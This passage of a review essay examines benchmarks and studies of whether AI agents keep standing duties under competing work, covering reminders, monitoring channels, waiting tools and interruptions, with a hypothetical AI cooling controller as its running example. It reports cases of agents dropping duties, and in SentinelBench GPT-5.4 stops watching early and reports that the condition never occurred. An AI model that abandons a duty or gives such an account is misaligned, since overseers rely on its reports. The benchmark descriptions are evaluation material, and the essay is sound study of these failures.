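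Mittal's abstract reports that compliance fell by 2–21% under the extra load, although the falls in the main results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. The largest fall came when o4-mini also had to solve five maths problems. Adding more problems did not always lower compliance further. DeepSeek followed the rule 78.5% of the time with one added problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five.

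Compliance fell most for rules that applied only at the end of the reply. With one added maths problem, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, while compliance with bans on particular words hardly fell in any model. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. The pattern is plausible, though, because a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase is due once, after the model has worked on something else.

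Many of the failures may have occurred because the models thought the rule applied only to the first task. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and said that no words should follow, then asked for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath, which Mittal counts as forgetting the rule. Of the 187 failures Mittal examined in which the model completed the added task correctly, 169 fall into categories where the model typically kept the rule in one part of the reply and broke it in another.

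This ambiguity also makes the study's apparent remedy harder to interpret. Compliance rose to 90–100% when Mittal put the rule under a prominent heading and ended the prompt with a reminder. However, that version left out the original writing task, so the rule could apply only to the one task that remained. In a separate experiment that changed only the reminder, adding it raised compliance by an average of about 2 to 6 points.

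In Mittal's tests, a formatting rule also reduced o4-mini's accuracy on the other task, solving maths problems. On single problems, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9%. The most dramatic figure Mittal reports, a drop from 93% to 27%, compares single problems without a rule to sets of three with one, so it mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of extra problems. Mittal did not test sets of three without a rule. A limit of 2,048 tokens on the model's output may also have cut some answers short.

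### Counting while doing something else

TriggerBench and Mittal's study don't show whether the models lacked the capacity to do both tasks or prioritized one. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested capacity more directly, with newer models. They showed each model a row of identical items and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Among models with a measurable limit, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

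Dai and Fan then placed a second task before the row and explicitly asked for both answers. The table shows the average capacity over five runs, relative to counting alone.

| Task before the row | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 items | 95 items |
| Grid of digits with its answer printed | 91% | 93% |
| Passage with a reading question | 103% | 90% |
| Chain of pointers to follow | 93% | 67% |
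| Rule to apply to a row of digits | 108% | 92% |
| Rule to apply to a grid of digits | 81% | 89% |

The grid with a printed answer and the reading passage are controls that add text but require little work. Most of the harder tasks lowered capacity no more than these controls did. The clear exception was the chain of pointers, in which each entry gives the location of the next. It reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to between 62 and 64 items in all five runs. Gemini's capacity was lower when it applied a rule to a grid than with counting alone, but Dai and Fan could not distinguish this drop from the effect of the printed-answer grid.

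The effect of applying the rule to a row of digits disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated the test five times. Single runs had misleadingly suggested strong interference, with capacity reduced to 64% in Gemini and 72% in Claude.

With the grid rule, Claude kept its count but answered the grid correctly only 65% of the time, although it could handle larger grids when the grid was its only task. Doing two tasks at once may therefore reduce performance on either one, and an evaluator who scores only one could miss the drop.

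### Why the added request displaces the duty

Zhang and colleagues attribute the overload losses to a bias towards following explicit instructions. Their best evidence is their own test of different prompts. Under overload, GPT-4o lost 41 points with the standard prompt and 23 when told to be vigilant. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points with the standard prompt and 38 when warned about false alarms. The competing requests were the same each time, so these large differences suggest that much of the loss depends on how the model ranks the two tasks rather than on how much it can handle. Gemma3-27B, a small model from Google, lost only 8 points, which also suggests that models without much reasoning can tolerate overload fairly well.

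#### Context length

The extra request is too short for context length to explain its effect. But length alone also makes unprompted reminders harder. When Zhang and colleagues extended the conversations in the clean versions to about 40,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 51.2%.

Zhang and colleagues wrote matched recall probes for 440 of the scenarios, and these include the direct questions that GPT-4o could still answer in long conversations. Each probe adds one question to the same conversation, such as where the user put a laptop charger. That question names the charger, while a trigger often has no words in common with the constraint, so recall and reminders differ in how hard the relevant information is to find as well as in whether anyone asked for it. The long-context comparison also used only clean conversations, so it can't show how well a model could retrieve a suspended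 task while handling another request.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, offer a mathematical reason why unprompted recall gets harder. Their assistant compares the current message with each of N stored memories and speaks up if the best match is good enough. Each irrelevant memory is another chance for a false match. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at α, the assistant can tolerate a false-match rate for each memory of only

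p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, p is 0.64% with 8 memories and 0.0025% with 2,048, so a relevant memory has to stand out much more clearly in the larger store. When Chen and Wang kept a threshold that had worked for 8 memories, false alarms rose from 5% to between 84% and 100%.

They also prove a limit for any method, including a language model that reads every memory:

hit rate ≤ α + √(α(1 − α)χ²/N)

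Here χ² measures how different a relevant memory looks from an irrelevant one. The formula assumes that the relevant memory is equally likely to be anywhere in the store and that the memories are independent, which is only roughly true of a conversation. The formula would still explain the gap between recall and reminders, because a direct question makes the relevant memory much easier to distinguish. The same reasoning would apply to a cooling agent with hundreds of old readings in its context.

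#### Exhausted reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that hard tasks use up a model's capacity to notice other things. They inserted each of 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition between the constraint and the trigger in 100 scenarios. Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solved the problem before it reached the trigger. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% of the time after those that took about 50,000.

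The model had finished reasoning by the time it reached the trigger, so it was not short of time or tokens. Zhang and colleagues had modified the chat format to keep all earlier reasoning in the context, so harder problems also produced longer contexts. Length alone could explain much of the fall, since the same model's accuracy dropped from 96% to 44% when they added unrelated material to conversations.

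To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues compared runs with between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The model gave the reminder in 47.1% of the 272 runs where it had solved the problem and 37.8% of the 143 where it had not. They call this 9.3-point gap statistically robust, but it is weak evidence for exhausted reasoning. Even if every run were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −1 to 19 points, and reusing the same problems and scenarios probably makes it wider.

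#### Weak cues and clutter

A trigger can fail because nothing in it points to the duty. In three of the TriggerBench groups, including attention recovery, at least 94% of the triggers share no content words with the constraint. These groups may overstate how often the problem occurs in practice. Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, used similar dialogues written by a language model, with no check on how hard they were to match. A search based on similarity of meaning failed on only 17–29% of them, though Groff calls the results preliminary.

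Weak cues can't explain all of the overload loss. When the trigger concerns one of the user's rules, it usually repeats words from that rule, but GPT-4.1's score still fell from 96.2% to 64.7% under overload. In attention recovery, a search for the six earlier messages most similar to the trigger found the suspended task in 91% of overloaded conversations, but those conversations had only about 11 messages, so the search returned about half of each one. The search did much worse on things left in a temporary state, where the added request cut its success from 72% to 24%. An agent that relies on such a search to remember its duties could miss one because the search never passes it to the model.

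Adding a request also adds text, which may do harm even if the model ignores it. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, separated the two effects by inserting sums between the words of a sentence. They told models either to ignore the sums or to solve them, then asked a question about the sentence. With implausible sentences, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to make more mistakes when told to solve the sums than when told to ignore them. For the other four models, the sums generally did as much harm when ignored as when solved. TriggerBench lacks a comparable control, such as an unrelated remark that needs no answer, so its overload losses may be partly due to the extra text.

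#### Evidence from inside the models

Mittal proposes that a demanding task comes to dominate the model's internal activity, leaving the formatting rule with less influence on each word, but did not examine that activity. Dai and Fan examined the internal activity of six models with public weights as they counted. When the count exceeded a model's capacity, they could still extract a weak signal of the true number from its early layers, but the signal had reversed by the last layer. The model had some information about the count that did not reach its answer, much as a controller can have a coolant reading in its context and not act on it. These models had no second task, so the finding does not show that competing work causes the loss.

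### Does an engaging conversation do extra harm?

None of these experiments shows that an engaging conversation makes a model more likely to drop a duty, beyond the effect of the work it adds. The competing requests in TriggerBench were mundane, such as a recipe for boiling pasta, and they were enough to make models drop many reminders. Nobody varied how interesting, emotional or insistent the user was. The pointer chain shows that the kind of work can matter as well as the amount of text, but it did not involve an engaging conversation.

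Human operators can become absorbed in a compelling display or a fault, and a model might similarly give more weight to a distressed user than to a routine question. An evaluator could test this by varying the tone of the added request while keeping its length and difficulty the same. Until someone does, there is no experimental evidence that a gripping conversation is more dangerous to an AI controller than a dull one that takes as many steps.

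### Newer models

Developers have since released successors to every chat model in TriggerBench and in Mittal's study. The newest chat model in either is GPT-5.2, and Dai and Fan's tests already include GPT-5.6. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer chat models. Chen and Wang returned to the TriggerBench data in October 2026, but they tested methods for searching memories.

Overload lowered GPT-4o's score by 41 points but GPT-5.2's by less than 7, which suggests that current models would miss few reminders in short conversations. This is weaker evidence about long conversations, since even GPT-5.2 with high reasoning fell from 92.6% to 78.3% under overload at about 40,000 tokens. An AI controller's context can easily grow to that length, and unlike these models, the controller may have to decide for itself when to look for the trigger.

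## Simulations of monitoring: does the agent look when nothing prompts it?

In the prompt experiments, the trigger always arrived in the conversation. An AI controller's trigger may instead be a reading in a system it has to query. Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 test whether agents look in time. In *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026), the information that makes some tasks due stays hidden until the agent asks for it. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft Research, June 2026) has agents watch a website until something happens.

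### One step of the PM-Bench week

PM-Bench adapts the Virtual Week board game into a text simulation with 80 steps, 10 to 13 per day. At every step, the agent reads a short scene and picks one of three everyday activities, which moves the week forward. It can also choose actions from a menu. Over the week, the menus mix 81 tasks, each due at a particular time or after a particular event, with 74 lures that are never due.

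Before choosing an activity, the agent can query any of the 11 hidden channels, which include an appointment portal. For fifteen tasks, only a channel other than the clock shows that they are due. The agent's instructions list the channels and warn that it must decide when to check them. Queries don't affect the score, and simulated time stands still until the agent picks an activity, so it could read all 11 channels at every step, 880 queries in all, with no penalty except the extra tokens used.

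One step takes place at breakfast. The activities are pouring coffee, opening a note and checking the window. The menu includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form, grabbing the grocery bag and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. The intake form is a real task, but it becomes due when the appointment portal posts it, which has not happened yet. The agent's choice of activity does not affect its score, and its other choices are scored as follows.

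| Actions the agent chooses | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotic and intake form | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intake form | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Liu and Gabriel add up these counts over all 80 steps and calculate F1 from the totals. They also confirm that a perfect player, who reads every necessary channel, can do every task on time, so every miss is avoidable.

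### Reminders, ledgers and teams

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models through the same week in several set-ups. In one, the agent kept a ledger of up to five pending tasks, which it rewrote at every step. In others, it received a "heartbeat", a periodic reminder that named channels worth checking without revealing their contents. Either the agent could turn these reminders on and off itself, or the harness imposed them every 30 or 60 simulated minutes. In the team set-up, three subagents suggested queries and tasks, and a coordinator made the final choice.

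The table gives the average F1 over the eight models, and totals for false alarms and queries. Each model had 15 tasks that depend on channels other than the clock, and the hidden-task column shows how many of these 120 the agents did on time. These counts follow from Liu and Gabriel's hit rates for each channel.

| Set-up | F1 | Hidden tasks done | False alarms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 4 (3.3%) | 199 | 106 |
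| With a ledger | 62.8% | 2 (1.7%) | 134 | 118 |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 12 (10.0%) | 178 | 130 |
| Forced reminders, 60 minutes | 56.6% | 13 (10.8%) | 422 | 172 |
| Forced reminders, 30 minutes | 57.8% | 19 (15.8%) | 489 | 203 |
| Team | 45.2% | 6 (5.0%) | 273 | 1,661 |

The 65.1% is the average score of all eight models with optional reminders, although Liu and Gabriel's abstract presents it as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest result in the study.

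Optional reminders' lead over the ledger also depends on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.0% alone and 71.9% with optional reminders. Without that model, the ledger would lead slightly, 65.0% to 64.1%. Liu and Gabriel ran each combination once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The hidden tasks are the clearest evidence that agents fail to look. A single agent without help made about 13 queries in the whole week and almost never did a task that depended on a channel other than the clock. Its hit rate was much higher on tasks that depended on the clock, at 46.4%. An agent can tell from a task due at 11:50 that it needs to check the time, but it can't tell from a task that depends on the appointment portal when the portal will change.

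#### More queries, more false alarms

With forced reminders every 30 minutes, agents checked nearly twice as often and found 19 hidden tasks in total, up from 4. But false alarms more than doubled, and average F1 fell by about 2 points. Most of the fall came from two models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 improved slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%.

The team made about 16 times as many queries as the single agents and scored 15 points lower. Seven of the eight models did worse as a team than alone. The team hit only 45.2% of the tasks whose cue was in the visible scene, which required no queries. A team differs from a single agent in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the extra queries lowered the score. For example, the coordinator was instructed to avoid speculative actions and may have been too cautious.

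Liu and Gabriel tested this by replaying the same runs without the coordinator and choosing every task that at least two of the three subagents had proposed. The number of hidden tasks done on time rose from 6 to 20, but there were 655 false alarms and F1 dropped to 37.2%. The subagents made their proposals before the system ran that step's queries, so many of the extra hits were probably guesses.

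Some agents looked and still failed to act. In one run with forced reminders, Qwen3-32B had a one-off task that somebody had moved to 11:00, the same time as a routine medication. The agent checked the clock, took the medication and left the other task undone. In another run, GPT-5.4 had two tasks due at the same step, one prompted by the scene and one it had accepted on an earlier day. It did only the prompted task. These lapses resemble, on a smaller scale, the one in the coolant example, where the agent had the low reading in its context and kept answering the engineer.

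### Later PM-Bench results

Two teams have since reported that agents score higher when given a separate record of what they intend to do. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, store each intention as a trigger, an action and a status. At every step, ordinary code picks out the intentions that could be due, and the model may query the channels they mention. An agent with a pending intake form therefore has a reason to check the appointment portal but not the laundry.

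With this system, DeepSeek-Chat's F1 rose from 67.7% to 82.9%, the highest published score on PM-Bench. The model had missed four of the seven tasks carried over from an earlier day but missed none with the store. Zhao and Wu did not report results for hidden-channel tasks separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better-aimed queries.

They also conclude that small models can beat the best published large-model agent, since one small Gemma model scored 66.2%. But the score they compare it with, Liu and Gabriel's 65.1%, is an average that includes several small models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, well above any of their own small models. Their system brought Qwen3-8B to only 57.2%, which suggests that the same model's 71.9% with simple optional reminders was due to chance.

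Bei and colleagues tested their memory system on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Scores ranged from 42% to 52% without a memory system and from 70% to 76% with theirs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, false alarms fell from 46 to 6 over the 80 steps, while on-time hits rose from 48% to 64%. The comparison slightly favors the system because two of the models, including Haiku, received feedback from the evaluator after each simulated day. In repeated runs on three models without that feedback, the system still beat the strongest alternative, but by only 2 points on average.

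None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Bei and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help run their experiments, but did not test either in the simulated week. Current models would probably score higher than GPT-5.4, but it is unknown how often they would check a quiet channel.

### Waiting for something to happen

SentinelBench has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, such as an email client, a stock trading site and a music service. Each site plays a scripted series of events over ten minutes of real time. In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch and report, for example when a share price reaches $520. In another 42 it also has to act, by opening messages to look for an attachment or applying for a job that mentions certain software. The agent fills in a contact form to signal that it has finished.

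In the remaining 20 tasks, the condition never occurs, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. Without these tasks, an agent could pass all the watch-only tasks by waiting nine and a half minutes and then reporting that the condition had occurred.

Maldaner and colleagues gave each model one of two tools for waiting. The sleep tool pauses the agent for a set number of seconds, after which the agent has to check the page itself. The wait tool takes a description of the event, such as a new email arriving. It compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second, and calls the model only when something new appears, to check whether the event has happened. The table shows the share of tasks each combination of model and tool completed.

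| Model and tool | Nothing happens (20) | Watch only (38) | Watch and act (42) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait | 95% | 92% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 70% | 76% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, wait | 95% | 63% | 12% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 100% | 53% | 14% | 46% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait | 95% | 50% | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 95% | 39% | 36% | 49% |

The totals make the weaker models look better than they are, because an agent that never reported anything would pass all 20 tasks in which nothing happens. GPT-4o with the sleep tool passed all 20, but completed only 26 of the 80 tasks with something to notice. GPT-5.4 completed 56 of those 80 with the wait tool and 54 with the sleep tool.

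Most of GPT-5.4's 7-point gain from the wait tool therefore came from the tasks in which nothing happened. When it had to check for itself, it sometimes stopped early. It ended one task by reporting that it "did not find any conversation where Diana Miller @mentioned you", although its job was to keep watching until she did. Maldaner and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting, and with more reasoning it might have kept checking for longer.

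For all three models, the wait tool was worse on tasks that also required action. A likely reason is that it watches only the open page. If an attachment is visible only inside a conversation, the tool can't detect it until the agent opens that conversation.

### Forty minutes of waiting

Maldaner and colleagues then slowed the scripts down so that tasks could last up to 40 minutes, and repeated the test with GPT-5.4.

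| | Wait tool | Sleep tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Highest cost of a task | $10.59 | $31.15 |
| Median reaction time | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

Most failures with the sleep tool happened because the agent gave up before the event. In the ten-minute version, agents with this tool often slept for only 5 or 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with the sleep tool, compared with 6 with the wait tool. The cost of a successful task therefore rose steadily with the length of the wait when agents used the sleep tool, but stayed roughly level when they used the wait tool.

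The difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in completed tasks is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 0 to 26 percentage points if the two sets of runs were independent samples.

Frequent checking did have one advantage, since agents with the sleep tool finished about 16 seconds sooner when they succeeded. These times exclude failures, such as runs in which the agent gave up or never noticed the event, and they cover carrying out the task and filling in the form as well as noticing the event. Even so, a median of 55 seconds would take almost half of the 120 seconds the cooling agent has between the pump failure and the shutdown. In the ten-minute runs, the wait tool's median was similar, but the mean was 81 seconds, so some reactions took much longer.

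### Better timing instead of more checking

In both benchmarks, the agents that checked most did worse overall. Checking can still be useful, since forced reminders in PM-Bench helped agents find more hidden tasks. The more successful designs gave the agent a reason to check at a particular moment. In Zhao and Wu's system, the reason is a pending intention that names a channel, and with the wait tool, it is a change on the page.

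Other experiments support this, though their tasks are less like a standing duty. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small model to decide when a language model should offer help to a computer user. They compared this with calling the language model at every event, with the same information. Calling the language model less often raised F1 for all 14 models they tried, by 3.2 points on average.

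*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that operate a computer by taking a screenshot, acting, sleeping for a fixed time and taking another screenshot. In the official scripts for one popular benchmark, the sleep ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. Su and colleagues replaced it with a small model that watches the screen continuously and wakes the agent when the page is ready. The model can also interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel an action that a change on the screen has made obsolete.

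Much of the benefit was in time saved. On 100 desktop tasks, the agent completed about as many as before but spent 33% less time on anything other than reasoning. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, or by roughly two tasks.

A separate watcher can also make mistakes. *The Agent Board* ran small simulated trials in which a language model read each event and decided which sleeping agents to wake. The model never woke an agent wrongly, but it missed 3.6% of due wake-ups. In the same paper's cost trial, an agent that kept polling cost about 165 times as much for the longest wait as for the shortest. The cheapest option was a plain external watcher without the board.

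### Nobody is talking to these agents

SentinelBench contains no competing conversation. The user gives the agent one job at the start and then leaves it alone, so diversion can't explain the agent's misses. The conditions it watches for also tend to last, as when an email stays in the inbox for an agent that checks late. Maldaner and colleagues list briefer events, such as a short dip in a share price, as future work.

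PM-Bench gives the agent something else to do at every step, but the work is very light. Pouring coffee and checking the window are both acceptable choices, and deliberating can't delay a query because the simulated clock doesn't advance while the agent deliberates. Liu and Gabriel did not run the week without these activities or with harder ones, so we can't tell from their results how much the activities contributed to the misses.

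Both benchmarks show that an agent can fail to look even when it has almost nothing else to do, so a miss during a conversation isn't always due to the conversation.

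## Simulations of interruption: does the agent respond to events that arrive while it works?

Unlike the monitoring benchmarks, five studies from 2026 give the agent a task and introduce an event while it works, such as an email, an alarm, a helper's report or a spoken question. In most of them, the agent receives the event without having to check for it. Misses therefore depend less on whether the agent checks, as they did in SentinelBench, and more on how soon it can respond and what it then does.

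### A clock that runs while the model thinks

In many agent tests, the simulated world stands still until the agent acts, so a model can reason for ten minutes without missing anything. In *Gaia2*, which Meta published in February 2026, simulated time keeps passing while the model generates text. The agent operates a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, and 160 of the scenarios depend on timing. In one, the user asks the agent to message colleagues to ask who will order a cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent has to order it.

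Each timed action must fall between 5 seconds before the target time and 25 seconds after it. For an action due immediately after an event, the target is 2 seconds after the event, so the agent has 27 seconds after the event to act.

An agent can miss the 27-second deadline just by reasoning slowly, even if it makes no error of judgement. Suppose each step takes 20 seconds. Notifications join the context only when a step starts, so an email that arrives just after a step begins has to wait for the next one. The agent then needs another 20 seconds to respond, so it acts about 40 seconds after the email arrived. With 10-second steps, it would act after about 20 seconds and meet the deadline.

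The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 at three reasoning settings show the effect.

| Reasoning setting | Long sequences of actions | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at long sequences of actions but worse at time-sensitive tasks. No model scored above 8.5% on the time-sensitive tasks when generation time counted. When Meta's researchers stopped counting it, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

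GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of these tasks when thinking took no time, so speed was not the only problem. Some of the tasks also require the agent to check for changes itself. For example, a user might ask it to buy a pair of shoes as soon as they are in stock, but the default settings send no notification about new products.

The researchers also let models make several tool calls at once. GPT-5 at its low setting then spent 207 seconds less on time-sensitive tasks on average, but its score was still only 1.0%. Finishing a task sooner does not guarantee that each action falls within its 30-second window.

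### Training with and without elapsed time

An agent trained in an environment where thinking takes no time has no reason to learn to think quickly. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, tested this with a simple learning agent rather than a language model. In each trial, the agent saw a task's difficulty and its deadline, which ranged from 0.3 to 8 seconds. It then chose one of five levels of deliberation, which took between 0.2 and 5 seconds, with slower levels being more accurate.

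They trained one agent with the clock running during deliberation and another with deliberation taking no time, then tested both agents under both conditions.

| Training condition | Success with the clock stopped | Success with the clock running | Timeouts with the clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock running | 46.1% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Clock stopped | 75.6% | 16.1% | 79.0% |

The agent trained with the clock stopped chose the slowest level about 94% of the time. An evaluator who also stopped the clock would rank it first, even though it would miss most deadlines in actual use. In a sequence of ten tasks, its timeout rate rose to 88.9%, compared with 3.7% for the other agent, because time spent on one task left less for the next.

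Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained to solve maths problems under a token budget. They rewarded one version only for correct answers within the budget and another for any correct answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the first version answered correctly within the limit 73.3% of the time and the second 28.4%. Without the limit, their accuracy was almost the same, at 76.5% and 78.6%. The budget-trained model therefore saved a lot of time with little loss of accuracy, but this result covers only maths problems, not a monitoring duty.

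### Leaving a task for an alarm

In the alarm experiment from the same paper, an agent patrols a grid of 64 squares with a checkpoint in each corner. Work at a checkpoint takes 20 ticks of the simulated clock and earns 1 point. Meanwhile, alarms go off at distant checkpoints with deadlines of 14 to 22 ticks. The agent earns 25 points for resolving an alarm and loses 20 if the alarm expires.

An agent that could change course at any tick resolved 90.9% of alarms, while one that could choose its next task only after finishing its current job resolved 51.5%. For example, if an alarm goes off just as the second agent begins checkpoint work, the agent has to work for 20 ticks, travel at least 5 squares and spend 2 ticks resolving the alarm. That takes at least 27 ticks, which is longer than any deadline. Scheduling theory predicts the same kind of loss when a coolant check can't interrupt an answer.

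In a harder version, the agent lost points for abandoning checkpoint work, and alarms expired after 7 to 12 ticks. Li and colleagues compared a learned policy with fixed rules.

| When the agent can leave its work | Alarms resolved |
|---|---|
| At any tick, by a learned policy | 62.8% |
| At any tick, by a detailed hand-written rule | 53.9% |
| At any tick, by a simple hand-written rule | 47.6% |
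| Only at the end of a phase of work | 34.9% |

The detailed rule accounted for distance, deadlines, progress and what would be lost by leaving, but its designers had tuned it to this grid. The learned policy came from a single training run, so its 9-point lead over the detailed rule is less certain than the much larger gap between the learned policy and waiting.

### Teaching maths while dinner cooks

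Li and colleagues also ran two simulations with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. In one, emails with deadlines arrived while an assistant wrote a long document. The assistant missed the deadline for 59.8% of emails when it saw them only after finishing the document, 42.6% when it checked at fixed intervals, and 31.5% when each email could interrupt it. Splitting the document into shorter parts reduced the 59.8% to 46.7%, even without interruptions. The document's text came from stored outputs, so the experiment could not show whether interruptions made the writing worse.

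The other simulation is closer to the cooling agent's situation. The model wrote explanations of maths problems while dishes cooked, and every token it wrote advanced the clock by one tick. With one dish, it finished the cooking in time in 26.6% of runs when kitchen signals stayed hidden until the end of an explanation, and in 93.8% when they could interrupt it. Most of the failures with delayed signals therefore came from learning about the dish too late.

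With several dishes, the task required more decisions. The model finished 93.6% of the time-critical dishes when signals interrupted it and it could choose what to do, and 91.3% when the software automatically made a standard response first. Once the model had information about an urgent dish, it seldom left that dish too long.

That result may not hold for a deployed agent, because the prompt listed the points for each dish and explanation and included advice on how to schedule them. There was also no pupil to ask another question or complain about being left waiting.

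### Helpers' results that arrive mid-task

An event can also change the work the agent is already doing. Coding agents such as Claude Code can give parts of a job to helper agents and keep working. By the time a helper reports back, the main agent may have made a decision that the report affects.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks built around reports that helpers send while the agent works. In one task, the agent has already agreed to buy something for $42 when a helper delivers an older offer, which the agent should ignore. In another, a helper declines its part of a restaurant delivery, and the agent must reassign that part without changing the other routes.

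Each task has one scored event and a checklist that the agent can't see. The checklist covers up to four requirements: changes the agent must make, work it must preserve, actions it must avoid and checks it must repeat. The process score P is the average over the requirements that apply. The outcome score Q measures how well the final result reflects the event. Both range from 0 to 1, and the event-handling score is

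100 × (P + Q) / 2

In one run, new requirements arrived while an agent was preparing a research proposal. The agent added them and kept the original goals but never checked the revised text, so P was 2/3. The finished proposal met the new requirements, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3.

That result was unusually good. Average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agents did worst when a helper's report arrived twice (8.6 on average) or when a helper failed (12.2).

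For three agents, Zeng and colleagues also scored what each would have done without seeing the report. These runs scored 3.7 to 16.1, compared with 19.2 to 39.7 when the agents saw it. A prepared correct response scored at least 96.4. The agents therefore used the reports but missed much of what the reports required. Telling them to rebuild their whole plan after every report added only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

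#### Did the interruptions distract the agents?

Zeng and colleagues compared delivering reports one at a time with holding them until every helper had finished. The nine agents completed an average of 26.0% of tasks when reports arrived one at a time and 29.7% when they arrived together. Every agent did worse when reports arrived one at a time, by between 1.0 and 6.0 percentage points.

Distraction is one possible explanation, but the two conditions also differ in what the agent knows when it acts. With batched delivery, the agent has every report before it has to use any of them, whereas with single delivery it can act too soon on incomplete information. In one run, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a helper still had a required file, and the shutdown cancelled the helper. In another task, two agents opened a database before any report had arrived, so no report could have distracted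 them at that point, and then filled in records based on assumptions.

The helpers also ran separately in the two conditions, so the main agents did not always receive the same reports. No condition included an interruption unrelated to the task, which would have tested distraction more directly.

A run that ends before the report arrives scores zero for event handling, so a low average can mean that an agent stopped early rather than responded badly. Each task tests only one event, so the scores don't measure how an agent copes when two events compete for its attention, as the delayed Airbus and the two jets did at Überlingen.

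### A separate model for conversation

None of these agents had to hold a conversation while working. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) studies a design in which a separate model, Jarvis, talks with the user while other agents work. Jarvis answers the user's questions and watches for decisions that need the user's judgement. The benchmark has 20 tasks for a single working agent and 10 projects for two or three working agents, and a language model plays the user.

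One measure is the gain in task score when Jarvis can consult the user, compared with agents working alone. With GPT-5.6-Sol as Jarvis, the gain was 4.9 to 24.7 points out of 100 on single-agent tasks, depending on the working agent, and 12.5 to 28.2 on the larger projects. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the working agent, the single-agent score rose from 59.0 to 83.1. Jarvis asked the user an average of 0.70 questions per task, so the gain was about 34 points per question.

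Chen and Chen chose tasks in which a decision from the user would improve the result. Jarvis averaged 0.70 questions per task, so it must have asked nothing in at least 6 of the 20 tasks. It may have overlooked the need for a decision, or been cautious about asking because its instructions discouraged unnecessary questions.

The second measure is how well Jarvis answers the user. About a quarter and three-quarters of the way through each run, the simulated user asked how the work was going and then a follow-up question. The five models tested as Jarvis scored between 82.5 and 96.3 out of 100. On average, they began speaking 1.3 to 2.1 seconds after the user stopped.

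These scores don't show that the design prevents diversion. Chen and Chen recorded the work in advance and replayed it while Jarvis answered, so no question could have delayed it. They also didn't test a working agent that answered the user itself. The gains in task score come from giving the agents access to the user's decisions, which they would need even if nobody interrupted them.

### Voice agents with unfinished work

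*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing attention diversion directly. It covers five commercial voice agents that can listen while speaking. Each agent had 140 conversations with a simulated user about everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or a meal, and the user interrupted it at set points.

#### New requests while tools are running

In some of the conversations, the user began with five requests, whose tools took 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds to run. The user could change the requests while the tools ran. The main measure was how often the agent obtained and reported every result the user still wanted. The table gives averages over the five agents, with 20 conversations per agent in each row.

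| What the user did | Results wanted | Agent followed the change | Agent reported every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made no change | 5 | – | 80% |
| Asked to hear one result first | 5 | 59% | 68% |
| Withdrew a request | 4 | 80% | 74% |
| Added a request | 6 | 94% | 59% |

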